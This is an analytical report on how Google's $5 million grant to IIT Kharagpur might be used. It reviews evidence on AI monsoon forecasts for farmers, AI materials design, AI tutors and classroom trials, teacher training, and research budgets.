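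The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany made the forecast about 40 days ahead. It predicted an average monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected late rain and bad news for those who had expected early rain. Among farmers who received it, beliefs about when the rain would come ended up 27% closer to the forecast date than in the comparison villages. The table shows how their decisions and results differed from the comparison group's.

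| Outcome | Rain forecast later than the farmer expected | Rain forecast earlier than the farmer expected |
|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | +21% |
| Farm output | −22% | +57% |
| Farm profit | −$341 | +$493 |
| Running a non-farm business | +42% | −35% |

The evidence is strongest for the changes in land. Severe floods disrupted the harvest, and the estimates of output and profit are imprecise even when the flooded farms are excluded. The evidence on non-farm businesses is only suggestive. Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast did not change how much they planted, which supports the conclusion that the forecast itself caused the changes among other farmers.

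Households in the forecast group averaged 7% higher food spending or consumption than the comparison group, a difference of about 93 cents per person over 30 days from a baseline of $13.22. A broader welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations. This is a small effect, though J-PAL says it is four times that of emergency loans in another study.

The lower profits in the first column don't necessarily mean that the forecast harmed those farmers, since a farmer who expects a shorter season may sensibly plant less and earn money elsewhere. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that one season's profits cannot settle whether a forecast helped or harmed farmers, because they don't include the bad seasons that a cautious farmer was guarding against. They would look at whether farmers change their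 decisions. That is a reasonable test only if the forecast is reliable and farmers understand it, since a wrong forecast can change decisions too. The Potsdam forecast was very accurate in the year of the trial, but over the past fifty years it would have been right about 73% of the time, so the trial doesn't show what happens to farmers when the forecast is wrong.

### AI forecasts by text message

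In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's start to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, including West Bengal. Aitken and colleagues built the system from a statistical model and two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. NeuralGCM combines the physics of the atmosphere with machine learning (Graham and Hoyer, 2025, *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*).

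The researchers wanted a start date that farmers could use. Rain that stops again can kill young plants, so they counted five wet days as the start of the monsoon only if no ten-day dry spell followed within the next 30 days. They also asked what a farmer would know without a forecast. In one region, based on historical records, the monsoon has a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June and about a 21% chance of starting at any time after that date. A farmer who has seen no rain by 26 June can rule out the earlier dates, so the farmer's estimate for the coming week should be 9 ÷ 21, or roughly 42%.

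This simple correction was hard to beat. The researchers did not consider the AI models' own forecasts good enough to send out beyond one week ahead. Combining the models with the corrected historical odds worked better. The team scored forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, and one week ahead the combined system's error was about 15% lower than that of the historical odds alone. It kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. These results cover 2000 to 2024, which overlaps with the AI models' training data. In an older test period, 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and extended three weeks ahead.

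The system also did well in 2025, when the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Each forecast covered a square of two degrees, more than 200 kilometres from north to south. But in seven squares, the first message went out after the rains had started by the researchers' definition.

This is encouraging for Kharagpur because much of the improvement came from work that a university can afford. Aitken and colleagues took weather models that others had already trained and added 124 years of rain-gauge records and a standard statistical method. They also held focus groups with farmers to find out which dates and wording made sense to them.

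There is less evidence on what the 38 million farmers gained. A survey found that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting, mostly by changing when they prepared land or sowed, according to *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms*, a news report citing the junior agriculture minister Ramnath Thakur. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have changed their plans anyway. In PxD's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, the economist Michael Kremer estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Kremer co-founded PxD, which helped deliver the messages, and is one of Aitken's co-authors. Text messages are so cheap that even a small benefit per farmer could produce a high ratio, but the estimate is not a measured result.

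In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI system, which issues weekly forecasts for 3,196 blocks, or sub-districts, up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Local forecasts matter because the national headline forecast can be a poor guide. On 15 May, the department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, five days early. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that a delayed monsoon and erratic rain in June followed, leaving small farmers less time to sow.

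### Will farmers use it?

Many farm technologies never reach small farmers. Fewer than 20% of Indian farmers use digital tools, according to a World Economic Forum report cited in Outlook Business' *Google Launches AI Tools for Indian Farms and Cultural Diversity*. A typical farmer earns about $1,500 a year and works 1.08 hectares, so AI services are hard to afford and such small farms are expensive to serve. Many farmers are also wary of products that nobody has properly tested.

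Free forecasts avoid much of the cost problem. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* gives the average farm size in Telangana, where the trial took place, as also one hectare. Fewer than 10% of farmers there got weather information from the government or its advisers, yet those who received the trial's forecast trusted it enough to change how much land they planted. But researchers took that forecast to the households, and farmers may trust a text from an unknown number less.

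Phones and literacy are a separate obstacle. Telangana now sends forecasts over WhatsApp as local-language text, voice notes and images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. The voice notes and images suit people who cannot read well, provided they have a smartphone. Automated voice calls work on any phone, and the state of Odisha tried them in 2025. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison of 1,007 farmers in areas that got calls and texts with 1,051 in areas that got only texts. The study's entry in PxD's registry gives no results. Both groups received the forecast, so the study can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself.

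Farmers seem to like the service. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that in phone surveys after a 2024 pilot, 90% of farmers found the forecasts useful for planting decisions and 89% wanted to keep getting them. However, PxD ran the pilot, and people often give polite answers to whoever provides a free service. None of this evidence addresses the objection for tools that farmers would have to buy, such as soil sensors or paid apps.

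### Finding new materials

Materials scientists face a similar choice between quick predictions and slower checks. They can imagine far more combinations of elements than any laboratory could make. For decades they have narrowed the options with density functional theory, a method that uses quantum mechanics to calculate a material's properties from the positions of its atoms. It works well for many materials, but a single calculation can take hours or days.

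An AI model can learn from thousands of finished calculations and then estimate the answer for a new material in a fraction of a second. One common design treats a crystal as a network, with atoms as points and links between neighbouring atoms. The model starts with a list of numbers for each atom, updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring atoms, and then combines them all into one prediction, such as how stable the crystal is or how well it conducts electricity.

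Generative models work in the opposite direction. A researcher specifies the properties, and the model generates structures that might have them, often by starting with a random arrangement of atoms and refining it step by step. At Kharagpur's January workshop, Prasenjit Sen, from a research institute in Allahabad, spoke about two such models for designing magnets without rare earths. These metals are used in the strong magnets in electric cars and wind turbines, and China dominates the supply.

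The proposals need several rounds of checking. Suppose a model screens 100,000 hypothetical candidate magnets, of which 100 would work. It correctly selects 90 of those but also wrongly selects 1% of the rest, adding 999 that don't work, so only about 8% of the shortlist is good. If slower quantum calculations then remove nine-tenths of the bad candidates and keep the good ones, about 190 remain, and nearly half of them work. A laboratory that makes and tests two samples a week would need less than two years for this list, compared with more than ten for the first one.

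In the laboratory, researchers try to make each material, use X-rays to check that its atoms are arranged as predicted, and measure its properties. Some candidates fail because nobody can find a way to make them. Others form a different structure, or lose their magnetism when they get hot. Researchers can use records of these failures to train a better model, so a university with both programmers and a working laboratory has an advantage over one with only computers.

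Kharagpur describes materials science as one of its strengths, but all seven speakers in the workshop's materials session came from elsewhere, including IIT Delhi, the oil company Shell and a defence institute in Pune. Pawan Goyal, a Kharagpur computer scientist, chaired the session. The programme lists no material that Kharagpur researchers designed with AI and made, though they may have published such work. The institute invited its own students and staff to pitch companies based on AI for science. It offered to recommend the best ideas for funding of up to 200,000 rupees at first and up to 5 million rupees, about $54,000, in later rounds.

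## What could the grant do for students and teachers?

The grant's research on educational technology, its AI courses and its campus tools could each succeed without the others. A team at Kharagpur might build an excellent tutoring program for schoolchildren without changing how the institute teaches its own students, or the institute might run many AI courses without finding out whether AI helps people learn.

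### What Kharagpur already offers

IIT Kharagpur can start its work on educational technology with the teaching advice that the Amplify Initiative is collecting. IIT Madras also works in this field, through a government-backed AI centre for education that Google supports.

The institute has more to build on in AI courses, with a department of AI and online programmes in AI and data science. The programmes' website lists ten teachers, seven from computer science and three from the AI department. They include Sudeshna Sarkar and Pawan Goyal from the January workshop. The site gives no enrolment figures, which will make it harder to judge later how far the grant expanded AI training.

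Courses for school teachers would need different content. Someone who teaches mathematics to 13-year-olds needs to know when a chatbot is helping a pupil and when it is doing the homework, but has little use for a lecture on training models.

The Pioneer reports that the campus tools should support both research and learning, but it doesn't name any. Researchers could get software for running experiments on shared computers, and lecturers could get a platform that turns course notes into a practice assistant.

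### How an AI tutor for an Indian syllabus works

A general chatbot may not explain photosynthesis in the terms or at the depth that an Indian examiner expects. Most Indian schools follow a syllabus based on textbooks from the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT). *GURUKUL AI* (Narang, Gosai and Singh, 2026) describes a free tutor built around these books for Classes 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18. Narang and Singh work at IIT Gandhinagar, in western India.

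They first collected 18,720 questions with answers from the textbooks, old exam papers and study websites. Of these, 8,213 were science questions and only 1,038 were Hindi questions. A Claude model removed questions that depended on a diagram, rewrote confusing ones and filled in missing parts. People then reviewed the results.

Next, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on these pairs. They froze the original model and trained a small set of extra numbers alongside it, which takes far less memory than retraining the whole model. The team used one type of data-centre chip, with 40 gigabytes of memory, which is within reach of a university laboratory.

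The third step is retrieval. The team had already cut the textbook chapters into passages of about 4,000 characters and used a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each time a pupil asks a question, such as why the sky is blue, the software turns the question into a list of numbers too. It then finds the five passages with the most similar lists, which should include the one on how air scatters light, and gives them to the tutor with the question. The tutor can then answer from the textbook instead of relying on its training.

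Pupils can use the site in English or Hindi. It also sets multiple-choice questions, marks written answers and suggests what to ask next. The model does poorly on problems that take several steps, and the team has left mathematics and physics off the site for now. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so a project started today would probably have less trouble with this.

### What the Gurukul AI test leaves unknown

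Narang and colleagues tested the tutor on 700 questions kept out of its training. One score measured how many words the tutor's answer shared, in the same order, with a model answer from the textbook. The other compared the meaning of the two answers, using lists of numbers like those in the retrieval step. Without retrieval, the meaning score fell by 13% and the word score by 6% to 8%, so the textbook passages seem to keep answers closer to the syllabus.

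Neither score directly measures whether an answer is right. The wrong answer "Plants release carbon dioxide during photosynthesis" would get a word score of about 83%, because it shares five of its six words with the correct answer, "Plants absorb carbon dioxide during photosynthesis". A teacher marking a sample of the answers would catch such errors.

The team also surveyed 43 school pupils and undergraduates who had tried the site. 89% said it improved their understanding, and 72% preferred it to their existing methods. But the team did not test them before and after they used the site, or compare them with pupils who had only the textbook. Their opinions are a poor substitute for such a test, because students often enjoy learning with AI more without learning more, as Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found in a November 2026 review of 52 studies.

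### Trials that found gains

Several randomised trials have measured learning. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the education research group Fab AI, tested Guided Learning in mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's chatbot that leads pupils through a problem with questions. Google and Eedi, a British learning platform, tested tutoring by text chat in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). In India, Muralidharan and Singh studied older-style software that adapts lessons to each pupil's level in *Adapting for scale* (2025). In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes let American undergraduates use an ordinary chatbot while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay on it.

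Most of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it.

| Trial | Students | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 1,763 | 8 weeks | +0.26 SD |
| United Kingdom, mathematics | 165 | Summer 2025 | 66.2% solved new problems, against 60.7% with human tutors alone |
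| India, mathematics and Hindi | Over 20 times as many as in an earlier trial | 18 months | +0.22 SD in mathematics, +0.20 SD in Hindi |
| United States, essay | 211 | Up to 35 minutes of study | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD a week later |

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates the Sierra Leone gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress. That implies that pupils there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the number of years is high partly because they were learning slowly before. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, which could be a problem in Indian classrooms where some pupils are years behind the syllabus.

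The British trial was small, and it tested AI working with human tutors, who checked every message before the pupil saw it. Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger trial, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks.

The Indian trial lasted longest and took place in public schools, so it is a good guide to what software can do there. But it tested a program that selects suitable exercises, and the result may not carry over to a chatbot that can write a pupil's essay.

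Google has begun testing Guided Learning in India too. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students' Mathematics* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) registers a trial in 100 classrooms across seven schools of City Montessori School, a private chain in Lucknow. Half the classrooms used Gemini in about half their mathematics lessons for eight to nine weeks, ending in February 2026. In January, Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* (2026) reported that pupils sought understanding in nearly three-quarters of conversations, but it gave no test scores. The trial's registry entry, last updated that month, has none either.

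A second Lucknow trial, in science, ran from April to September 2026. Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman write in *Pre-Analysis Plan* that it covers 16 campuses. Even good results from Lucknow might not carry over to ordinary government schools, because the mathematics trial supplied laptops and had field staff in the schools every day to charge the laptops and fix problems.

### When pupils let AI do the work

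Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in high-school mathematics in Turkey. According to Walker and colleagues, pupils who used it as a general chatbot did worse than others when they later worked without it. Bastani's team also tried a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and concluded that AI "without guardrails can harm learning".

Homework marks can hide this kind of harm. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* (2026) reports that homework scores rose by 18% for pupils who had used AI for six months, and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. But in exams they scored 20% below classmates who had not used it. If the pupils chose whether to use AI, some of that gap may have existed already.

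*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), a study of an AI tutor for university mathematics, found a milder version of the same pattern. Students with the tutor averaged 99.6% on two homework assignments, against 96.6% for those without it, but did no better on the midterm exams.

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who asked the chatbot to explain things still had an advantage a week later. Students who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it. This fits the Turkish result, but the evidence is limited. Only 9% of the students who used AI had it write for them, which is probably about seven people, and they chose to do so rather than being assigned to.

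### Which features seem to matter

The most obvious difference is whether the tutor gives away the answer. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question and 2% contained a direct solution. Pupils' requests for a solution fell from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last.

Teachers also decided when and how pupils used the tool. In Sierra Leone they designed the lessons and led the discussions, and 69% of pupils reached the target of 12 hours, whereas only about 5% of pupils typically use voluntary learning software as much as its makers recommend. Muralidharan and Singh likewise fitted their software into the school timetable. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in Nigeria that used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English classes guided by a teacher.

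Pupils may also need lessons in how to use AI. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports on an international school test of 760,000 students, in which 15-year-olds answered questions about chatbots. Scores were lower where AI wrote pupils' essays, unless the pupils had learned in lessons to check its work. This was a survey, so other differences between the schools could explain the result.

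None of these features guarantees success. Walker and colleagues found that specialised tutors don't always beat general chatbots, and that researchers still can't tell which features matter most. Contractor and Reyes found their gains with a standard version of ChatGPT, used under supervision and followed by a test.

The evidence suggests an inexpensive experiment for a tutor like Gurukul AI, whose chat mode answers questions directly. Kharagpur could build one version that answers straight away and another that waits until the pupil has made an attempt, then compare how pupils do on a test without either. The experiment would also be a good use for the teaching advice from Amplify, since a hint that works for one exam or language may confuse pupils preparing for a different exam or working in a different language.

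### Training teachers

Over the years, Google has given digital training to more than a million Indian teachers, according to its *Building the Future of Learning*, which also announces a new national programme on using AI for lesson design and paperwork. In 2024, Google.org gave $4 million to the Central Square Foundation for AI Samarth, which brings AI lessons to government schools and trains teachers, students and parents. The programme is meant to reach more than 5 million people over four years, according to EdTechReview. The $4 million comes to about 80 cents per person, enough for online material but not for much individual help.

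Google's AI training for teachers leaves room for IIT Kharagpur to contribute in its own state, West Bengal. The AI Educator Series, a course designed for use on phones, starts in Assamese, Hindi, Marathi, Telugu, Odia and Punjabi, but not in Bengali, West Bengal's main language. Free Press Journal's *Google Partners With Governments, UNICEF For AI Education Push In India* lists the governments of Maharashtra, Chhattisgarh, Assam and Ladakh and Punjab's school board as partners, but not West Bengal. Google plans to expand the course.

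All these figures measure how many people a programme reaches, not whether teachers changed their lessons or pupils learned more. A trial in Turkey gives some reason for concern. Alp Sungu and colleagues studied 193 teachers in a private school chain and gave some of them an AI assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Those teachers used it for ten weeks, mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that their pupils found lessons less enjoyable and less interesting than other pupils did. Average exam results did not change, but results fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

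Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI writes, while weaker ones use it unchanged. His team did not watch lessons or study the materials, so this is a guess. The teachers without the assistant could also use other AI tools, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

Other uses look better. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, an earlier Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that AI saved teachers planning time without lowering the quality of lessons. Walker and colleagues add that teachers who received AI drafts or suggestions gave pupils more and better feedback in the same time. A course for teachers in West Bengal could therefore spend less time on generating worksheets and more on giving feedback and correcting what the AI produces.

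These trials tested tools, so they provide little evidence about the value of a training course. In the Lucknow mathematics trial, the same teachers taught classes with and without Gemini, and all received training. Any benefit from the training would reach both groups of pupils, so comparing the groups can't measure it.

### AI tools for the campus

Two American trials are relevant to how Kharagpur might spend its capacity-building money. The University of Maryland had developed an AI assistant and was considering it for all 40,000 students, but its provost asked the researcher Jing Liu to test it first. In autumn 2025, Liu chose 15 of 30 professors at random to add the assistant to their classes. Student engagement and grades fell, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

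In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), lecturers designed their own AI tools. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Lecturers built extra exam practice, simulated business clients for students to interview, and coaching programs that asked students questions. In supervised exams, mostly on paper, students with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than students in classes that had to wait a term for them. The margin of error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

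Li and colleagues credit the freedom they gave to lecturers, who know their own students. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare lecturers' own designs with a single standard tool. The lecturers also had technical support and a place to share ideas, and they needed this help. One lecturer rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, and it still gave away the answers to discussion questions.

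If Kharagpur follows this example, it will need both software and people to help lecturers. The software should let each lecturer change how the assistant behaves. Google is taking a broader approach at Chaudhary Charan Singh University in Meerut, where it plans to use its cloud services and Gemini for tutoring, teaching materials and administration. It calls the project India's first AI-enabled state university. Google has not said whether it plans something similar at Kharagpur.

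### How to tell whether the money worked

The best measure of a tutoring program is an exam that pupils take without AI, ideally both at the end of the trial and some months later. Almost nothing is known about effects that last longer than a few weeks. The researchers should compare the program with ordinary lessons in ordinary schools and report results separately for pupils who started out behind.

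Such a trial has to be large, or it could easily miss a real benefit of typical size. The Lucknow researchers calculated that 100 classrooms would give them an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.206 SD. But the median gain in randomised trials in schools is only 0.10 SD, according to a study that Li and colleagues cite. A trial would need about four times as many classrooms, roughly 420, to have the same chance of detecting a gain that small.

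For teacher training, Kharagpur could choose at random which schools go first and compare their pupils with those in schools still waiting. Pupils' exam results and interest in lessons would both matter, since in Turkey interest fell even where marks did not. Observers could visit some lessons to see whether teachers correct the AI's material before using it. For its own AI courses, the institute could compare enrolment before and after the grant, and have outside examiners mark a final practical project to see what students can do.

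The institute could introduce campus tools one department at a time, also in random order, and compare exam marks. Course evaluations would not be enough, because in the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose while students' ratings of their courses showed no clear change.

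## How much research can $5 million buy?

Five million dollars pays for many doctoral students in India but much less computing. Google has not published how it divided the money, so the budgets here are illustrations. They assume that the grant is worth about 46 crore rupees, all in cash, and that Kharagpur spends it over five years.

### Students and research staff

Suppose a doctoral student costs 10 lakh (one million) rupees a year, or about $10,800. Five years would cost 50 lakh, or half a crore, so the $5 million (about 46 crore) would pay for 92 students and nothing else.

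Stipends alone come to less than half of that. The education ministry's 2023 rates are 37,000 rupees a month for a junior research fellow and 42,000 for a senior one, according to NDTV's *Education Ministry Hikes Stipends For PhD Students And Scholars*. A student who spends two years on the junior rate and three on the senior rate receives:

(24 × 37,000) + (36 × 42,000) = 2,400,000 rupees

The grant would cover the stipends of 191 students at 24 lakh rupees each. Research associates, who usually have a doctorate, start at 58,000 rupees a month, so the grant could instead employ 132 of them for five years.

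By this measure the grant is large. Those 191 students would do 955 years of doctoral work. In December 2025, Google said it had supported nearly 1,000 years of PhD-level research in India over the previous five years, at more than 25 institutions.

But students also need computers, travel and fieldwork, which the 10 lakh estimate leaves room for and the stipend does not. They need supervisors too, and Kharagpur may have more than before. It selected 249 faculty members between October 2025 and mid-June 2026, of whom 151 were new recruits (Shukla, 2026, *IIT Kharagpur saw 15 admissions to sports, Science Olympiad seats*).

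Stipends may also go up. The 2023 revision raised both student rates by about a fifth, and in May 2026 a national association of research scholars was asking for another increase (Shukla, 2026, *‘Affecting Mental Health’: AIRSA demands higher JRF, SRF fellowships, timely disbursement*). A second rise of a fifth at the start of the grant would cut the number of students from 191 to 159.

Universities usually keep part of a research grant for shared costs such as administration and electricity. IIT Mandi, in northern India, expects an overhead of 20% on sponsored research. If Kharagpur kept 20% of Google's money, it would have 36.8 crore rupees left for the projects. Some of the overhead would still reach researchers, because Kharagpur uses part of its project overheads to pay for its faculty's own research, according to its *Annual Accounts 2024-25*.

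The institute could also invest the money and spend only the returns. In 2019 Vinod Gupta, an American businessman who graduated from Kharagpur, endowed a professorship this way with $1 million. The gift tops up a senior professor's salary, according to *Call to expand AI research by IIT* (Chowdhury, 2019), a report in the Kolkata newspaper The Telegraph. If the 46 crore rupees earned 4% a year after inflation, it would provide 1.84 crore a year, enough for 38 doctoral stipends at a time. The returns would take 25 years to support as much doctoral work as spending the whole grant in five. Google wants the grant to "accelerate" research, which suggests that it expects the institute to spend the money sooner.

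### Chips, instruments and data

Low Indian salaries do little to reduce the cost of computing, because AI chips are priced in dollars on a world market. If a data-centre AI chip rents for $2 an hour, running one all year would cost $17,520, or about 16 lakh rupees, which is more than three annual doctoral stipends. The whole grant would rent 57 chips for five years, or 28 at $4 an hour.

How far 57 chips would go depends on the kind of training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for every token and every parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Gurukul AI, the school tutor from Gandhinagar, uses a model with 8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on another 100 billion tokens, the amount NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used in their experiment, would take:

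6 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 4.8 × 10²¹ operations

A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 3,300 hours, so the run would cost roughly $6,700. Kharagpur could afford dozens of such runs. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 150 times as much computing and cost about $1 million, a fifth of the grant for one attempt at a small model, before paying anyone to prepare the data. The institute would get far more research from adapting existing models, as Banerjee did with Soteria.

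Laboratory instruments are expensive too. Kharagpur's accounts for 2024–25 include a precision meter for electrical measurements that cost 25 lakh, a satellite positioning system at 40 lakh and digital storage equipment at 83 lakh. The meter alone cost slightly more than a student's stipend for five years. These costs matter most in materials science, where researchers have to make and measure the materials they identify with a model. The institute told its auditors that equipment bought for sponsored projects belongs to the sponsor, so Google might own anything bought with its money.

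Collecting knowledge from experts could be cheap. Suppose an expert gets 3,000 rupees a day, a little more than a research associate earns in a working day, and writes ten queries. A reviewer on the same pay checks ten a day. Each finished query then costs 600 rupees. At that price, a collection the size of Amplify's African pilot, which had 8,091 queries, would cost about 49 lakh rupees. Paying 259 recruits for a day of training would add 8 lakh, bringing the total to just over 1% of the grant. Doctors might want much more than 3,000 rupees, and the estimate leaves out the staff who run the workshops. Even at five times the price, the collection would use only about 6% of the grant.

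### A mixed budget

A realistic budget has to cover all three parts of the grant. The one below uses the official stipend rates and IIT Mandi's overhead. The chip and data costs come from the assumptions above, and the other amounts are guesses.

| Use of the money over five years | Crore rupees |
|---|---|
| Overhead, at 20% of the total | 9.2 |
| Stipends for 40 doctoral students | 9.6 |
| Their computers, travel and fieldwork, at 2 lakh a year each | 4.0 |
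| 12 research associates | 4.2 |
| Eight rented chips, running all the time | 6.5 |
| Five expert datasets, each the size of the African pilot | 2.8 |
| One large classroom trial | 4.0 |
| AI courses and teacher training | 3.0 |
| Campus software and support | 2.7 |
| Total | 46.0 |

Divided equally, this would give each of the four fields ten doctoral students and three research associates, a good-sized university research group that could finish several substantial projects in five years. The teacher-training money would come to 3,000 rupees for each of 10,000 teachers if the institute spent nothing on its other courses.

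The trial would need roughly 420 classrooms and would have about 95,000 rupees for each. That might pay for tests and visits, but not for a set of laptops. The budget also has no money for a farm trial or laboratory equipment. Renting another eight chips would cost as much as 27 doctoral stipends, so a team that wants more computing has to fund far fewer people.

If Google paid part of the grant in credits for its cloud services, the credits could replace the money for chips and perhaps for campus software, 9.2 crore in all. If they made up more than a fifth of the grant, Kharagpur would have to make cuts elsewhere or find more cash.

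### What a leading AI company spends

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In rupees that is about 2.2 lakh, more than five months of a doctoral stipend. At this rate, the grant would last:

$5,000,000 ÷ $2,400 = 2,083 researcher-days

At 260 working days a year, that is eight years of AI use for one person, excluding salary. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 of AI use a day. One of them would use up the grant in 217 working days.

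The comparison is rough because list prices are what customers pay, and OpenAI runs its own models, so its costs are probably lower. A university can also use cheaper models. If the 40 students in the mixed budget each used $5 worth of AI a day, the bill over five years would be ₹2.4 crore, nearly all of the money budgeted for campus software. Google could reduce that bill by giving the students access to Gemini.

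Still, the difference affects which research Kharagpur should choose. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that do tasks on their own, now complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users. A student could leave an agent to watch an experiment overnight. But a company that can run thousands of such experiments will usually beat a university at improving general-purpose models. It has less of an advantage in surveying monsoon crops in West Bengal or persuading schools to take part in a trial, where local staff and contacts matter more.

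### The grant and Kharagpur's other income

The grant is a small addition to the institute's overall funds. The table compares it with some of Kharagpur's other money, using the 2024–25 accounts and the director's figures for 2025–26.

| Money for Kharagpur | Crore rupees | Google's grant as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Main central government grants, 2024–25 | 940.7 | 4.9 |
| Sponsored research projects secured, 2025–26 | 359 | 12.8 |
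| Housing ministry money for one centre, 2024–25 | 250 | 18.4 |
| Industrial consultancy projects, 2025–26 | 55 | 83.6 |

The sponsored research projects are the closest match to Google's grant. The institute secured 336 of them during the year, worth 359 crore in total and 1.07 crore on average, so Google's money equals about 43 average projects. Many of the projects secured probably run for several years, as Google's grant may. The grant is a substantial amount from one company, though public bodies and other sponsors still provide much more.

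The government grants are less comparable, because they arrive every year and mostly pay for running the institute. If Kharagpur received Google's money over five years, it would get 9.2 crore a year, about 1% of those grants. The government grants rose by 155 crore between 2023–24 and 2024–25, more than three times Google's entire grant. Even so, the institute reports spending 86 crore more than it received from the government and covering the difference from other income.

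The 250 crore from India's housing ministry is for a centre of excellence, apparently in urban planning. By the end of March 2025 the institute had spent only 0.42 crore of it and had earned nearly 10 crore in interest. The low spending may be deliberate if the ministry meant the money as an endowment. Either way, the size of a grant is a poor measure of how much research it has paid for so far.

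Another $5 million commitment to Kharagpur is easy to confuse with Google's. It dates from March 2026 and is for the Jyoti Chatterjee school.

### Earlier money for AI at Kharagpur

Google's grant is about eight times as large as Capillary Technologies' earlier gift for AI at the institute, though inflation since then makes the real difference smaller. Capillary, a software company that began at Kharagpur, gave 5.64 crore rupees for computers, software and course design, according to Tech Observer's *IIT Kharagpur gets Rs 5.64 crore from Capillary Technologies*. In 2017 the institute said it needed 20 crore for the core infrastructure of an AI centre, Firstpost reported. The centre opened in 2018 with little more than a quarter of that sum.

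In the 2019 interview with Chowdhury, Gupta suggested that the institute raise $25 million to $50 million for a world-class AI centre, and at one point he mentioned $100 million. He wanted Kharagpur to ask Pichai for the money and offer to name the centre after him. Google has now given $5 million, which is between a tenth and a fifth of the $25 million to $50 million Gupta suggested, and not all of it is for research.

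His figure was for building a large centre, so $5 million may still be enough for applied projects. An earlier $2 million gift from Gupta helped the institute set up a management school and a school of intellectual property law. Few other alumni could match Google's sum. The IIT Kharagpur Foundation USA, a charity through which graduates support the institute, had total assets of $3.85 million at the end of 2025.

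In 2020 IIT Kharagpur also set up the AI4ICPS hub, a separate foundation that turns AI prototypes into products that industry can make on a large scale, according to The Week (2020). Debdoot Sheet, who led the project, said that decades of work on AI had mostly stayed in software and that getting inventions ready for production was crucial. If a Google-funded team designed a good soil sensor or a new magnet, the hub would be an obvious place to take it, but manufacturing would need separate funding because the mixed budget above includes none for it.

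### Google's other grants in India

Google has paid for AI work at several other Indian institutions. Information on the first two grants below comes from The Free Press Journal's *#GoogleForIndia2022* (2022), and information on the 2025 grants comes from Google. Wadhwani AI is an Indian non-profit that builds AI tools for public services.

| Announced | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
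| December 2022 | IIT Madras | $1 million | A centre for responsible AI, including research on bias in India |
| December 2022 | Wadhwani AI | About $1 million | AI models for farming |
| December 2025 | Four government AI centres | $8 million in total | Health, cities, education and farming |
| December 2025 | IIT Bombay | $2 million | A research hub for Indic languages |
| December 2025 | Wadhwani AI | $2.5 million | An assistant for community health and childcare workers |
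| December 2025 | Wadhwani AI | $2 million | A language model and app for farmers |
| November 2026 | IIT Kharagpur | $5 million | Research in four fields, education and campus tools |

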